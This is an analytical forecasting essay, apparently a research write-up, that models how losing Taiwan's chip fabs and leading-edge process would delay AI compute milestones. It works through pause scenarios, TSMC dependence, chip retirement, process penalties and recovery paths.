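A forecaster who models the loss of a fab as a pause in production has to choose how far production falls, how long it stays down and at what level it restarts. The restart level often matters most. In the running example, a three-year halt can delay the main milestone by three years or by a little over three months, depending on that level.

### Four meanings of a pause

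Production in the example runs at about 69 units a year today, between the 50 units of the past year and the 100 of the coming one. Forecasters could call any of these four events a pause:

- A halt that restarts at the old level. Factories make nothing for three years, then resume at 69 units a year and grow from there. The stock stays at 100 units for three years and then follows the baseline three years late, so every later milestone slips by exactly 3.0 years.
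- A halt that restarts on the baseline. Factories make nothing for three years, but in the fourth year they deliver the 800 units they would have made anyway. The stock is then 100 × 2^t − 700, because the 700 units due during the halt never arrive. It reaches 3,200 units after 5.3 years, a delay of 3.4 months.
- A freeze. Factories go on making 69 units a year for three years, then production starts doubling again. They add 208 units during the freeze, and afterwards the stock is 208 + 100 × 2^(t−3). The delay is 2.9 years.
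- A lasting cut. Production falls by 80% today and grows at the old rate from the lower starting point. The stock is 80 + 20 × 2^t, and the delay is 2.3 years.

| Event | Stock after 3 years | Stock after 5 years | Delay to 200 units | Delay to 3,200 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | 800 | 3,200 | none | none |
| Halt, restart at the old level | 100 | 400 | 3.0 years | 3.0 years |
| Halt, restart on the baseline | 100 | 2,500 | 2.2 years | 3.4 months |
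| Freeze for three years | 308 | 608 | 5 months | 2.9 years |
| Lasting cut of 80% | 240 | 720 | 1.6 years | 2.3 years |

Freezing production delays the main milestone almost as much as halting production and restarting at the old level, because both remove three years of growth and the 208 units made during the freeze are a small part of the 3,200 needed. A freeze also delays the main milestone longer than a halt that later returns to the baseline, but the order is reversed for the nearer milestone. That milestone needs only 100 more units, so a freeze delays it by five months, while a halt that later returns to the baseline delays it by more than two years.

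If a halt lasts h years and production then returns to the baseline, the missing chips amount to 2^h − 1 times today's stock. For a milestone of m times today's stock that the baseline reaches after the halt ends, the delay in years is

log(1 + (2^h − 1)/m) / log(2)

A one-year halt of this kind delays the main milestone by 16 days, the same delay as destroying every installed chip, because each removes 100 units. A five-year halt delays it by about a year. Such halts cause longer delays when compute grows more slowly. If compute grew by only 1.25× a year, a three-year halt would delay a milestone five years away by 1.2 years.

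Production can return to the baseline after a halt only if the existing fabs are intact, builders finish the new fabs planned for the years of the halt, and toolmakers keep delivering machines. A short blockade might come close to meeting these conditions. Taiwan gets 30–40% of its electricity from gas, which arrives by sea, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), so a blockade could stop the fabs without damaging them. If expansion stopped too, it would be better to represent production as restarting at its pre-halt level. If an invasion destroys the fabs, the restart depends on factories elsewhere, and a lasting cut is the simplest way to represent what they can make.

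### How much AI chip production depends on Taiwan

An 80% cut is a convenient figure that understates the actual dependence. *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (DW, April 2026) put TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips at over 90%. The Taipei Times (2026), covering a report on the state of AI, wrote that TSMC makes nearly all of them. Neither estimate separates TSMC's factory in Arizona from those in Taiwan.

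All other manufacturers, including Samsung and Intel, therefore share less than a tenth of the market. They make so few of the leading AI chip designers' processors that Epoch AI counts only TSMC's wafers when it estimates how much advanced logic these designers use. Samsung matters more for memory, where it and SK Hynix, both in South Korea, are two of the three main makers. Their plants could survive a war confined to Taiwan.

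TSMC Arizona has one fab in volume production. It makes chips of the 4-nanometre generation, including Nvidia's Blackwell AI processors (The Daily Upside, *TSMC Considers New Plant in Lone Star State*). In July the fab was still increasing its output (Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026). AI chips get only part of that output, since the Arizona site's customers include Apple and Qualcomm as well as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom (The Korea Times, *Trump heads to Arizona next week for high-stakes expansion*, 2026). TSMC has finished building a second fab there and plans to start volume production in the third quarter of 2027 (Observer, *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC's A.I. Demand Surges*, 2026). Most of the company's expansion is still in Taiwan, where it is developing 13 chipmaking and packaging facilities, compared with five or six overseas.

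The Daily Upside reports that TSMC also ships the vast majority of its Arizona chips to Taiwan for packaging, using a process called CoWoS, and aims to have CoWoS capacity in Arizona by 2029. If Taiwan's plants stopped tomorrow, the Arizona fab could keep making processors, but few would become working AI chips until someone else packaged them.

Logic wafers would be easier to redirect to AI chips than packaging capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. The surviving fabs could therefore make more AI processors by making fewer phone and computer chips. Almost no packaging capacity could be redirected this way, because AI chips already use nearly all of it.

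A forecaster who wants one number for the immediate cut should therefore use at least 90%, and close to 100% for the months before other plants take over the packaging. In the running example, a lasting cut of 90% delays the main milestone by 3.3 years, and a cut of 95% delays it by 4.3 years. Arizona's contribution could account for the difference between these two cuts, so the year its chips no longer need to go to Taiwan for packaging matters as much as the number of wafers it makes.

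### How fast the installed chips wear out

The installed chips would remain after such a loss. The Taipei Times reported in April that the world had AI computing power equal to about 17.1 million H100s. The running example assumes that chips never wear out, which starts to matter when production is down by 90% or more.

*GATE* assumes that 30% of the stock retires each year. For a stock of 100 units and production of 130 units a year, the stock shrinks in the first year if production falls by more than 77%, to less than the 30 units that retire.

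| Lasting cut in production | Stock after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96 | 119 | 187 |
| 90% | 83 | 84 | 111 |
| 95% | 77 | 67 | 73 |
| 100% | 70 | 49 | 34 |

Three years after a 95% cut in chip production, the stock is still smaller than on the day of the shock, even though production has grown eightfold from its low point.

The 30% retirement rate is probably too high for a shortage, because owners would have few new chips to replace working ones. Epoch AI's 2023 forecast uses a twelve-year life for chips once they stop improving. If a twelfth of the stock retired each year, 77 units would remain after a three-year halt instead of 34. Electricity costs would not force many retirements, since an H100 uses about $1,000 of electricity a year and rents for over $15,000, according to figures Epoch AI cites. A shortage would probably push the rent up.

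A constant retirement rate also assumes that new and old chips are equally likely to be retired. If chips instead lasted exactly five years, very few would be near the end of their lives today, because about half of a stock that doubles every year is less than a year old. After a complete halt in production, 77% of the stock would remain after three years, 52% after four and none after five. A forecaster who assumed a constant rate would overstate the early losses and miss the steep drop in the fifth year.

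Wear has little effect on a distant milestone once production recovers. With 30% retirement, wear adds two days to the main milestone's delay after a three-year halt if production restarts at its old level. If production returns to the baseline instead, wear cuts the delay from 3.4 months to 1.8, because many of the missing chips would have worn out by then anyway. Wear can lengthen the delay for nearer milestones. After an 80% cut, it raises the delay in reaching 200 units from 1.6 years to 2.1.

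### When compute growth stops in the AI Futures Model

The analysis so far has held algorithms fixed, so a permanent stop in compute growth puts any higher milestone out of reach. The AI Futures Model lets algorithms keep improving. In an online discussion, one of its developers described a run that stopped growth in both training and experiment compute at the start of 2027. With Daniel Kokotajlo's parameters at the time, the Automated Coder moved from 2030 to 2039. Superintelligence, which the model had placed 1.33 years after the Automated Coder, now took well over five years more.

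The stop in this run is more severe than the freeze in the running example. Under the freeze, factories still add chips at a steady rate, so the stock keeps growing. In this run, the developer's compute stays level, as if new chips only replaced those that wear out.

The developer explained the result with a simplified calculation. Ten times more experiment compute multiplies research effort by about 2.5, and a hundred times more labour multiplies it by about 3. Experiment compute is growing by about 3× a year and labour by 2×, but the forecasters expect these rates to slow to 2× and 1.5× by 2030. At those rates, compute growth multiplies research effort by 1.3 to 1.55 a year, and labour growth by only 1.1 to 1.2. Compute accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort, so if compute stopped growing, about 30% of that growth would remain.

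Algorithmic progress does not drop to 30% of its former speed at once, because the effort already under way continues and only the additional effort is missing. The developer estimated that over the first twelve years, algorithms would improve at about half the speed they otherwise would have. Growth in training compute, which provides roughly the other half of AI progress, stops completely. With half of the progress continuing at half speed, AI advances at about a quarter of its original pace. This matches the run, in which a wait of about three years became twelve. The calculation ignores AI's growing share of the research, which could soften the slowdown or be limited by a shortage of experiment compute. The developer thought these effects roughly cancelled out.

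The developer warned that the result is highly sensitive to timing because the shock affects the flow of new compute rather than the existing stock. In a second run, compute growth stopped at the start of 2029, and the Automated Coder arrived in March 2031, 2.2 years later. Without the stop it would have arrived after 1.2 years, so the delay was about one year, compared with nine in the first run. If compute would normally grow 2× to 3× a year, an AI company whose compute stays level for one year ends up with between a third and a half of what it would otherwise have had. After three level years, it has between a 27th and an eighth.

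This warning matters more now because the dates have moved. In August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the median date for the Automated Coder at November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland. A stop at the start of 2027 would come ten months before Kokotajlo's date, and if the slowdown were no worse than in the second run, it would delay that date by less than ten months. Lifland's date is three years after the stop, about as far off as the Automated Coder was in the first run, so the same stop could delay it by many years.

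By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed progress substantially. This milestone is harder than the Automated Coder and is reached when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. They changed their forecasts mainly because of an estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. They calculated that AI had already sped up progress by 1.7×, which even their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance. A model that was so wrong about the current speed may also be wrong about how a loss of compute would affect progress.

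The model has been fragile in other ways. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in it and notes that one of them, which sets whether each further doubling of the time horizon gets easier, could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter matters much less in the speed-up method that the forecasters now prefer. The nine-year delay comes from one set of parameters in an earlier version, so it is better as evidence that a long stop can cause a long delay than as an estimate of the delay from a stop in 2027.

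### A simulated invasion of Taiwan

A 2025 forum post, *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, tried to simulate a fab loss directly. It uses two fictional companies from the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. OpenBrain's compute starts at 6.4 × 10^26 operations a month in May 2025 and grows by 3.375× a year. DeepCent's starts at about a ninth of that and grows by 5× a year.

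The post assumes that an invasion would leave both countries with only their own chips. American AI companies' share of the former world supply would fall from over 90% to between 5% and 7.5%. The code therefore divides OpenBrain's production by a number between 12 and 18, a cut of 92% to 94%, close to what the evidence on Taiwan's share suggests. It also multiplies OpenBrain's compute and production by 2.5, on the assumption that the US government gives the company its rivals' chips.

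The code divides production by N once, then from the next month grows it at the same monthly rate as before the invasion. This models a lasting cut with no halt in growth. Production, including the rivals' share, returns to its pre-invasion rate after 2.0 years if N is 12 and 2.4 years if N is 18. The table shows how much this choice affects the results, with N set to 18 and compute measured in multiples of the pooled stock on the day of the invasion.

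| Years after the invasion | No invasion | Production regrows at 3.375× a year, as in the code | Production stays at the cut level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 38 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 438 | 25 | 1.4 |

If chip production regrows after the cut, no milestone is delayed by more than 2.4 years compared with a pooled company that kept its suppliers. If production stays at the cut level, compute does not double within five years.

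The assumption affects the post's own dates much less. In the post, if the invasion happens in November 2026, the two companies have done the same total number of operations 41 months after May 2025. Holding OpenBrain's production at the cut level brings that tie forward by only about a month, because the tie comes less than two years after the invasion, and until then OpenBrain mostly uses chips that it or its rivals already had.

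China's chip supply has a larger effect on the tie. The post says that both countries would have to rely on domestic chips, but the code cuts only OpenBrain's production, while DeepCent's compute keeps growing fivefold a year. If DeepCent also lost chips from Taiwan, it would take much longer to catch up, or might never catch up.

Projections for later milestones depend on whether the remaining fabs could expand by 3.375× a year. The post gets this rate by multiplying 2.25× growth in the world's compute production by 1.5× growth in the share that goes to AI. AI's share cannot keep growing 1.5× a year, because it cannot exceed 100%. According to The Daily Upside, TSMC's production capacity has grown by only mid-single-digit percentages a year since 2024, while the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about 2.5× a year. Most of that increase must have come from better chips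 and from giving AI more of the existing capacity, rather than from new fabs. The fabs that survived an invasion could also switch wafers from phones to AI, but once they had switched all of them, further growth would have to come from better chips or new fabs.

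## A lower or slower hardware path after losing the leading-edge process

The production cuts so far have not distinguished between losing wafer output and losing the leading-edge process. If the world loses only wafer output, the surviving fabs make fewer chips of the same quality. If it also loses the leading-edge process, every new chip does less work per dollar and per unit of electricity, and a data centre that retires a worn-out chip might be unable to buy another as good.

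Losing the leading-edge process can lower the hardware path or slow it. Manufacturers fall back to an older process, which divides price-performance by a constant factor, causing a level drop. If later generations also arrive at longer intervals, price-performance grows more slowly and the gap to the baseline widens every year. A single delay, after which generations arrive at the old pace, only makes the level drop bigger.

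### How fast AI chips are improving

Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that price-performance has grown 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval from 36% to 66%. The analysis divides the combined performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by what their buyers paid. It multiplies a chip's operations by the number of bits in each, so a chip that does twice as many operations at half the precision doesn't count as better. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found 41% a year using launch prices and 16-bit performance for Nvidia's data-centre chips since 2007.

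Neither trend is smooth. Epoch AI found that price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A forecaster would get very different rates by measuring the trend just before and just after a new generation of chips.

Price-performance accounts for less than half of the growth in compute. Dividing the 2.5× annual growth in computing power sold by the 1.49× annual growth in price-performance from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* leaves about 1.7× for the growth in spending. If chips stopped improving and spending grew as before, production in the running example would still grow by 1.34× a year (2 divided by 1.49). Losing the process can't slow growth below that rate unless it also reduces spending or chip designers make their products worse.

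### What one process generation adds

Manufacturers name their processes after lengths, such as 5 nanometres (nm), but the names no longer match any dimension on the chip. The gains from a newer process are more transistors in the same area, lower power and faster switching. *Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, estimates these gains for several generations. TSMC (2025) gives targets for a future process, A14, which it plans to start producing in 2028. The targets are relative to N2, which is now in production, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *TSMC Tech Symposium 2026 By the Numbers* (2026). The density figure for A14 is from TechNode's *TSMC to begin production of next-gen A14 1.4nm process in 2028* (2025).

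| Step | Transistors per area | Power | Speed | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 nm to 7 nm | 2.5× | 39% lower | 35% higher | 38% lower |
| 7 nm to 5 nm | 1.8× | 30% lower | 45% higher | 16% lower |
| 5 nm to 3 nm | 1.6× | unchanged | 13% higher | 4% lower |
| N2 to A14 | over 1.2× | up to 30% lower, or: | up to 15% higher | not given |

The upper three rows are based on sources from 2017 and 2019, so the values for the newest processes are projections. The cost column is the least reliable. If transistor cost followed directly from the article's own wafer prices and areas, a 3 nm transistor would be about 20% cheaper than a 5 nm one, not 4%.

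Density gains are getting smaller, and some announced processes improve very little on their predecessors. A13, a shrunken version of A14, takes up 6% less area, according to TSMC (2026). Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* reports that N2U, an extension of N2, offers 3–4% more speed or 8–10% less power. It also reports that A16, a process planned between N2 and A14, has slipped to 2027, so the baseline already includes some delay. Forecasters who assume that losing a generation halves performance, based on the old rule that each generation doubles it, will overstate the loss.

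Power savings also matter less in a shortage. If chip production falls by 90%, data centres planned for many more chips will have electricity to spare. The compute from each wafer still being produced then matters most, and that depends on density and speed.

### How much of past progress came from the process

Only the process's contribution to the 49% is at risk. Nvidia's engineers would still know how to design chips after a war over Taiwan. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has estimated what each source of progress contributed. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, divides a 5,000-fold gain in single-chip performance over 12 years roughly as follows:

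- 32× from number formats, as AI arithmetic went from 32 bits to 4
- 12.5× from complex instructions, which carry out many multiplications at once and so waste less energy on overhead
- 3× from the process
- 2× from sparsity, which means skipping multiplications by zero
- 2× from die size, since a Blackwell chip joins two of the largest pieces of silicon that current equipment can print

In a talk in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally said he used performance per watt to measure the process's share. The process names, which went from 28 nm to 4 nm, would imply a sevenfold gain. A threefold gain over 12 years is 9.6% a year.

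Blackwell is evidence that designers can improve performance substantially on a nearly unchanged process. Dally lists its predecessor, the H100, as a 5 nm chip and Blackwell as a 4 nm one. In Epoch AI's data for late 2025, the two main Blackwell products gave 1.8 and 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100. Part of that gain would be lost in a shortage, because, as Dally acknowledged, Nvidia counts two dies as one Blackwell chip. Two dies use twice the silicon, so the second adds nothing to the compute from each wafer. Joining them also takes advanced packaging, most of which is in Taiwan.

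Other evidence suggests that 9.6% is too low. The H100 performs 1.8 times as many operations per watt as the A100, which came out two years earlier, and it moved from a 7 nm to a 5 nm process. The 30% power saving in the table would alone allow 1.4 times as many operations per watt. On that estimate, the process supplied about 60% of the improvement, a gain of 19% a year. TSMC's target for A14, 30% less power than N2 about three years later, implies an intermediate gain of up to 13% a year.

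Dally's split also wrongly treats the factors as independent. Complex instructions need circuits, which take up transistors that a better process provides. An article from SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, separates a chip's gains into those from better transistors and those from design. In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) argue that specialised designs bring smaller and smaller gains if the number of transistors on a chip stops growing. If so, losing the leading-edge process would also slow design progress, though perhaps only after several years.

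Number formats can't contribute as much again either. Designers can halve a 4-bit format only twice more, and Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that such gains could continue. Dally still expects about another tenfold gain in efficiency from sparsity, number formats and moving data less. If he is wrong, the manufacturing process will matter more to future growth than it has so far.

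A reasonable range for the process's contribution is therefore 10% to 19% a year, or between a quarter and a little under half of price-performance growth. The range mixes performance per watt with performance per dollar. For AI chips, these two measures are closer than you would expect from transistor costs, because Nvidia charges far more than a chip costs to make and buyers pay for what the whole chip can do.

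### The penalty for an older process

The cleanest way to measure the effect of falling back would be to compare one design made on two processes. Nvidia's A100 and A40, both from its 2020 generation, can't be used to estimate how much performance is lost by moving from TSMC to Samsung, because their designs differ too much. TSMC made the A100's chip, the GA100, and Samsung made the A40's, the GA102. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that GA100 has 32 units for 64-bit arithmetic in each processor cluster, while GA102 has 2. GA102 also trades some computing features for graphics hardware. Any difference in speed between the A100 and the A40 therefore mostly reflects what Nvidia built them for.

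*Defying Moore* avoids this problem by moving one imaginary design from process to process. It divides the running time of an AI workload by what holds it back: arithmetic, memory bandwidth (the rate at which data reaches the chip), or waiting for individual results, called latency. For large language models the shares are about 64%, 26% and 10%. Moving the design from 12 nm to 3 nm fits 6.7 times as much arithmetic into the same area and runs it 2.2 times as fast, a 14.5-fold gain. Memory bandwidth stays the same, because the memory sits on separate chips. If latency improves with the square root of the extra area, the whole workload speeds up by

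1 / (0.26/1 + 0.64/14.5 + 0.10/2.6) = 2.9

So a large gain in raw arithmetic yields a 2.9-fold gain in useful work. By the same method, going back from 5 nm to 7 nm slows language models by a factor of 1.3, and going back to 12 nm slows them by a factor of 2.6.

The article tests its formula on two Nvidia chips. The formula predicts that the language model BERT will run 2.3 times as fast on the A100 as on the V100, and the measured figure is 2.1. The test used the chips' actual bandwidth and peak arithmetic speed, so it supports the formula but not the claim that bandwidth is independent of the manufacturing process. That claim still fits a scenario in which war is confined to Taiwan, because the South Korean memory plants could be spared.

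Forecasters who count compute in FLOP should use a larger penalty than 1.3, because a chip's rated peak performance stays the same even when memory slows the chip down. At equal clock speed, a 7 nm chip can do at most 1/1.8 as much arithmetic as a 5 nm chip of the same size.

In the running example, the penalty applies to new chips only. If production keeps doubling but each wafer yields 1.3 times less compute, the main milestone slips by about four months. A factor of 1.8 delays it by 10 months and a factor of 2.6 by 16 months. The penalty adds little to the delay from a large loss of wafers. A 90% production cut alone delays the milestone by 3.3 years, and a 1.3-fold penalty raises that to 3.7 years.

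The drop in quality might be small for the AI chips on sale now. The Arizona fab can already make Blackwell processors, so the problem for that generation is how many can be made. The penalty would come later, as Nvidia and its competitors gave up plans to use newer processes. At the high end, Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre on how Taiwan might protect its chip industry, put the extra cost of training on older processes at less than 10 to 20 times. They give no calculation, and *Defying Moore* suggests that the factor is well below 10 for anything as recent as 12 nm.

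Better designs could make up part of the loss. *Defying Moore* simulates a specialised 12 nm AI chip called Galileo. One version trains AI models 2.2 times as fast as the A100 on average across several kinds of workload. A larger version trains them about 1.1 times as fast as the H100. But it is slower than the H100 at training BERT, the workload most like today's language models, because the H100 can switch to 8-bit arithmetic. Nobody has built Galileo, and its makers would need software to rival Nvidia's. Developing a chip typically takes about 18 months, according to the article.

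Galileo also doesn't show that the process is unimportant, because designers in the undamaged world could specialise too, on better transistors. A redesign shrinks the level drop only if a shortage pushes companies to make improvements they would otherwise have put off.

### When growth falls from 2 to 1.5

A growth slowdown behaves differently from all the losses considered so far. Suppose the running example loses no production at first, but production then grows by 1.5× a year instead of doubling. It still starts at 69 units a year, and the stock after t years, relative to today's, is

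1 + (log 2 / log 1.5) × (1.5^t − 1)

The slower path reaches the main milestone of 3,200 units after 7.3 years instead of 5, which happens to be the same 2.3-year delay that an 80% level drop causes. The baseline reaches 1,024 times today's stock in ten years. The slower path delays that milestone by 5.8 years, while the level drop still delays it by 2.3. For distant milestones, each extra year on the baseline adds about 0.7 years to the slower path's delay. The slower path delays the nearer milestone of 200 units by less than two months.

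The next table compares several growth rates. The last column adds an 80% cut in production on the day of the shock.

| Production growth after the shock | What it represents | Delay to 3,200 units | Delay to 102,400 units | Delay to 3,200 units with an 80% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | No slowdown | none | none | 2.3 years |
| 1.82 | Process stops improving, if it was worth 10% a year | 6 months | 1.3 years | 3.2 years |
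| 1.68 | Process stops improving, if it was worth 19% a year | 1.1 years | 2.8 years | 4.2 years |
| 1.5 | Price-performance grows 12% a year instead of 49% | 2.3 years | 5.8 years | 6.1 years |
| 1.34 | Price-performance stops improving | 4.0 years | 10.6 years | 9.3 years |

After an 80% cut, production has to grow fivefold to return to its old level, which takes 2.3 years if it doubles annually and 4.0 years if it grows by 1.5× a year. A slowdown to 1.5× annual growth also causes a delay of 2.3 years on its own, but the cut and the slowdown together cause a delay of 6.1 years. Adding the two separate delays therefore underestimates the total.

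Growth of 1.5 is also a severe assumption. Even if process improvements contribute 19% a year, the upper estimate, ending them permanently would not slow growth that much. Design progress or spending growth would also have to slow. Slower growth in the number of wafers could have the same effect, but then the forecaster should not also count the missing wafers as a production cut. The table leaves algorithms fixed, though *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* argues that slower compute growth also slows algorithmic progress.

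How long the slowdown lasts matters as much as its size. If production grew by 1.5× a year for three years and then doubled annually again, the milestones at five and ten years would both slip by about 1.2 years. Production would be 58% below the baseline when the slowdown ended and would stay 58% below it, so the temporary slowdown would cause a lasting level drop. If the process stopped improving but other sources of growth continued, each year of standstill would delay distant milestones by 7 to 13 weeks.

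### Would the slowdown last?

The best argument for a lasting slowdown is that much of the knowledge needed to run a leading-edge fab is what Yadav and Reason call tacit, meaning that it is hard to write down or pass on. They consider whether Taiwan might evacuate a crucial subset of TSMC's roughly 73,000 employees to keep their skills from China. Even if Taiwan won the war, some evacuees might not return, because they had found better jobs abroad or because of what happened to them during the fighting.

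TSMC would also lose most of the sales that pay for its research. Davidson's model, described earlier, gives a rough idea of the effect. Its hardware equation makes the growth rate of price-performance proportional to current research effort, so losing a third of the world's hardware research would cut that growth rate by a third. In the running example, production would then grow by about 1.75× a year. Growth would fall to 1.5× if the world lost about 70% of its hardware research. That seems too much for the loss of a single manufacturer, since chip designers, toolmakers and rival fabs also do research. A shortage would also raise chip prices, and the surviving manufacturers could spend some of the extra revenue on research.

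Suppliers would suffer too. TSMC owns half of all the machines ASML has made, according to Yadav and Reason, and its technicians maintain them constantly. If those machines were lost, ASML would lose a major customer and much of what it learns from seeing its equipment in use. But ASML, which is in the Netherlands, would still know how to build more. Wafer production would fall until ASML replaced the machines, though the process itself would not be lost with them.

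Yadav and Reason name Japan and South Korea as the most likely destinations for engineers evacuated from Taiwan. Taiwan would lose engineers who joined South Korea's Samsung, but they could help Samsung improve its own process. If they were killed, or trapped in Taiwan without working fabs, their knowledge might be lost to everyone. A forecast of a lasting slowdown should therefore depend more on what happens to the engineers than to the buildings.

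Yadav and Reason cite Japan as a warning because its chip industry declined in the 1990s and has struggled to recover. But other countries' manufacturers took over, and the world's chips did not improve more slowly. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the late 1990s as the peak of processor improvement from better transistors. Japan is an imperfect precedent because it declined gradually while its rivals were already strong, whereas a war could remove the leader in weeks. Still, its decline is evidence that a country can lose its position in chipmaking for decades without slowing global progress in chips.

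TSMC's next-generation process, A14, was also well advanced before any war. In April 2025 the company reported that A14's yield, the share of chips that work, was ahead of schedule. If enough engineers and records survived, another fab could continue the work instead of starting over, though adapting the process to different machines would take time. Estimates of how long rivals would need to match TSMC vary widely.

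Direct evidence is thin, and Yadav and Reason list the difficulty of replicating a fab's expertise as an open question. The arguments fit a slowdown of several years better than a permanent one, because they concern people, revenue and suppliers, which other companies can eventually replace. A forecaster who uses a lower growth rate should therefore give it an end date.

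## A catch-up path as replacement capacity is built

A growth slowdown that ends after a few years still leaves compute permanently below the baseline. The gap closes only if production grows faster than the baseline for a while. This could happen if the surviving chipmakers replaced Taiwan's fabs and also built the ones they had already planned. Three numbers describe such a recovery:

- The initial loss, ℓ, is the share of AI chip production that stops on the day of the shock. It covers fabs and packaging plants, minus whatever surviving factories can switch to AI chips within a few months.
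- The waiting time, w, is how long the missing share stays at ℓ before the first replacement factory delivers chips.
- The halving time, h, is how long the missing share then takes to fall by half. It depends on how many fabs builders can work on at once, how fast toolmakers deliver machines, and how fast yields rise.

Once the waiting time is over, the share of baseline production still missing in year t is

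ℓ × 2^(−(t − w)/h)

In the running example, where baseline production doubles every year, the chips that have failed to arrive by then add up to

100 × ℓ × [2^w − 1 + 2^w × (2^(b(t − w)) − 1)/b], with b = 1 − 1/h

The term 2^w − 1 counts the chips lost during the wait, and the rest counts those lost during the recovery. Subtracting the total from the baseline stock of 100 × 2^t gives the stock on the catch-up path. The formula applies only when h is not 1.

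### An 80% loss that halves every two years

If production falls by 80%, recovery starts at once and the missing share halves every two years, production starts at 20% of the baseline and reaches 60% after two years and 80% after four. The cumulative shortfall t years after the loss is 160 × (2^(t/2) − 1) units. The stock is therefore 134 units after one year instead of 200, and 2,455 after five years instead of 3,200. It reaches the earlier milestone of 200 units about nine months late and the main milestone of 3,200 units about four months late.

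The main milestone slips less even though more chips are missing by then. The shortfall grows about 11-fold, from 66 units after one year to 745 after five, but production on the damaged path grows about 32-fold over the same period, so the factories make up the larger shortfall in less time. A milestone ten years away would slip by less than four weeks.

On a catch-up path, the damage is worst at the start, and the nearer milestone depends on those early chips. By contrast, the damage from a growth slowdown builds up over time, so a slowdown barely delays the nearer milestone but can delay the main one by years.

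The table shows the results of varying the three numbers. Its fourth column shows when production returns to its rate on the day of the shock, which is what most published recovery estimates are meant to predict.

| Initial loss | Waiting time | Halving time | Old production rate regained after | Delay to 200 units | Delay to 3,200 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | none | 2 years | 1.1 years | 9 months | 4 months |
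| 80% | none | 4 years | 1.4 years | 1.0 year | 8 months |
| 80% | 2 years | 2 years | 2.1 years | 1.5 years | 8 months |
| 80% | 4.5 years | 2 years | 2.3 years | 1.6 years | 1.4 years |
| 95% | 2 years | 2 years | 2.4 years | 2.0 years | 10 months |
| 95% | 4.5 years | 2 years | 4.3 years | 3.4 years | 1.6 years |
| 80% | gap never closes | – | 2.3 years | 1.6 years | 2.3 years |

The nearer milestone is delayed more than the main one only if the gap starts closing early enough. With an 80% loss and a 4.5-year wait before the gap starts closing, the two delays are almost equal. If the gap never closes, the loss becomes the lasting cut described earlier, and the main milestone is delayed more.

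A constant halving time also implies that production can grow very fast. In the first row, production has to grow 12-fold in two years, because it rises from 20% to 60% of a baseline that itself grows fourfold. After a 95% loss and a two-year wait, it has to grow 42-fold in the next two years. If production could at most quadruple each year, the main milestone would slip by 1.1 years instead of 10 months, and the nearer one by 2.6 years instead of 2.0. For very large losses, capping the growth rate is therefore safer than assuming a halving time.

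### How long a new fab takes

Epoch AI estimates that a chipmaker needs about two years to upgrade an existing fab significantly. The new machines, which come largely from ASML, take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and the chipmaker spends the remaining time installing them and raising the yield. A new leading-edge fab takes four to five years, including about three years of construction at TSMC's Arizona site. Construction of American fabs generally took about 2.5 years between 2010 and 2020. Permits and preparation can add several years. Federal environmental reviews took 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, though Epoch AI expects them to matter less in the current political climate.

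These figures look much longer than *GATE*'s 1.6 to 2.2 years because they also cover the time before construction. Epoch AI starts counting when investors can credibly commit to the project and stops somewhere between the first chips and full capacity. A forecaster who uses Epoch AI's whole lead time as w and then adds a slow rise in yield will count part of that rise twice.

Replacement fabs in the United States would take longer to build than TSMC's record in Taiwan suggests. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* reports that a US fab takes about twice as long to build as one in Taiwan. TrendForce, a market research firm, attributes the longer construction times in the United States and Europe mainly to slow permits and the lack of round-the-clock building work.

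Some replacement capacity is already under construction. *Taiwan ramps up plans for overseas chipmaking as threat from China looms* (Semafor, December 2025) reported that TSMC planned to open its next Arizona plant sooner than expected and to make more advanced chips in a new Japanese plant than it had intended. The second Arizona fab, due in the third quarter of 2027, would add wafers within a year of a war in late 2026, but those wafers would still need packaging.

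A single waiting time is therefore a simplification. Surviving fabs could switch some wafers to AI within months, the second Arizona fab would follow in 2027, upgrades elsewhere would take about two years, and fabs not yet under construction would take four or five. For a milestone one or two years away, a forecaster mainly needs to consider the switched wafers, the second Arizona fab, and any packaging plants that can handle the wafers. For the five-year milestone, the forecaster also has to estimate how many new fabs would begin construction in the first months after the shock.

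Samsung and Intel's contribution is the hardest part of the recovery to put a date on. Both run advanced fabs outside Taiwan, but chipmakers rarely publish their yields, and a fab that opens on time with a poor yield produces few working chips. An announced opening date therefore gives w at best, and little information about h.

### Moving Nvidia's designs to Samsung

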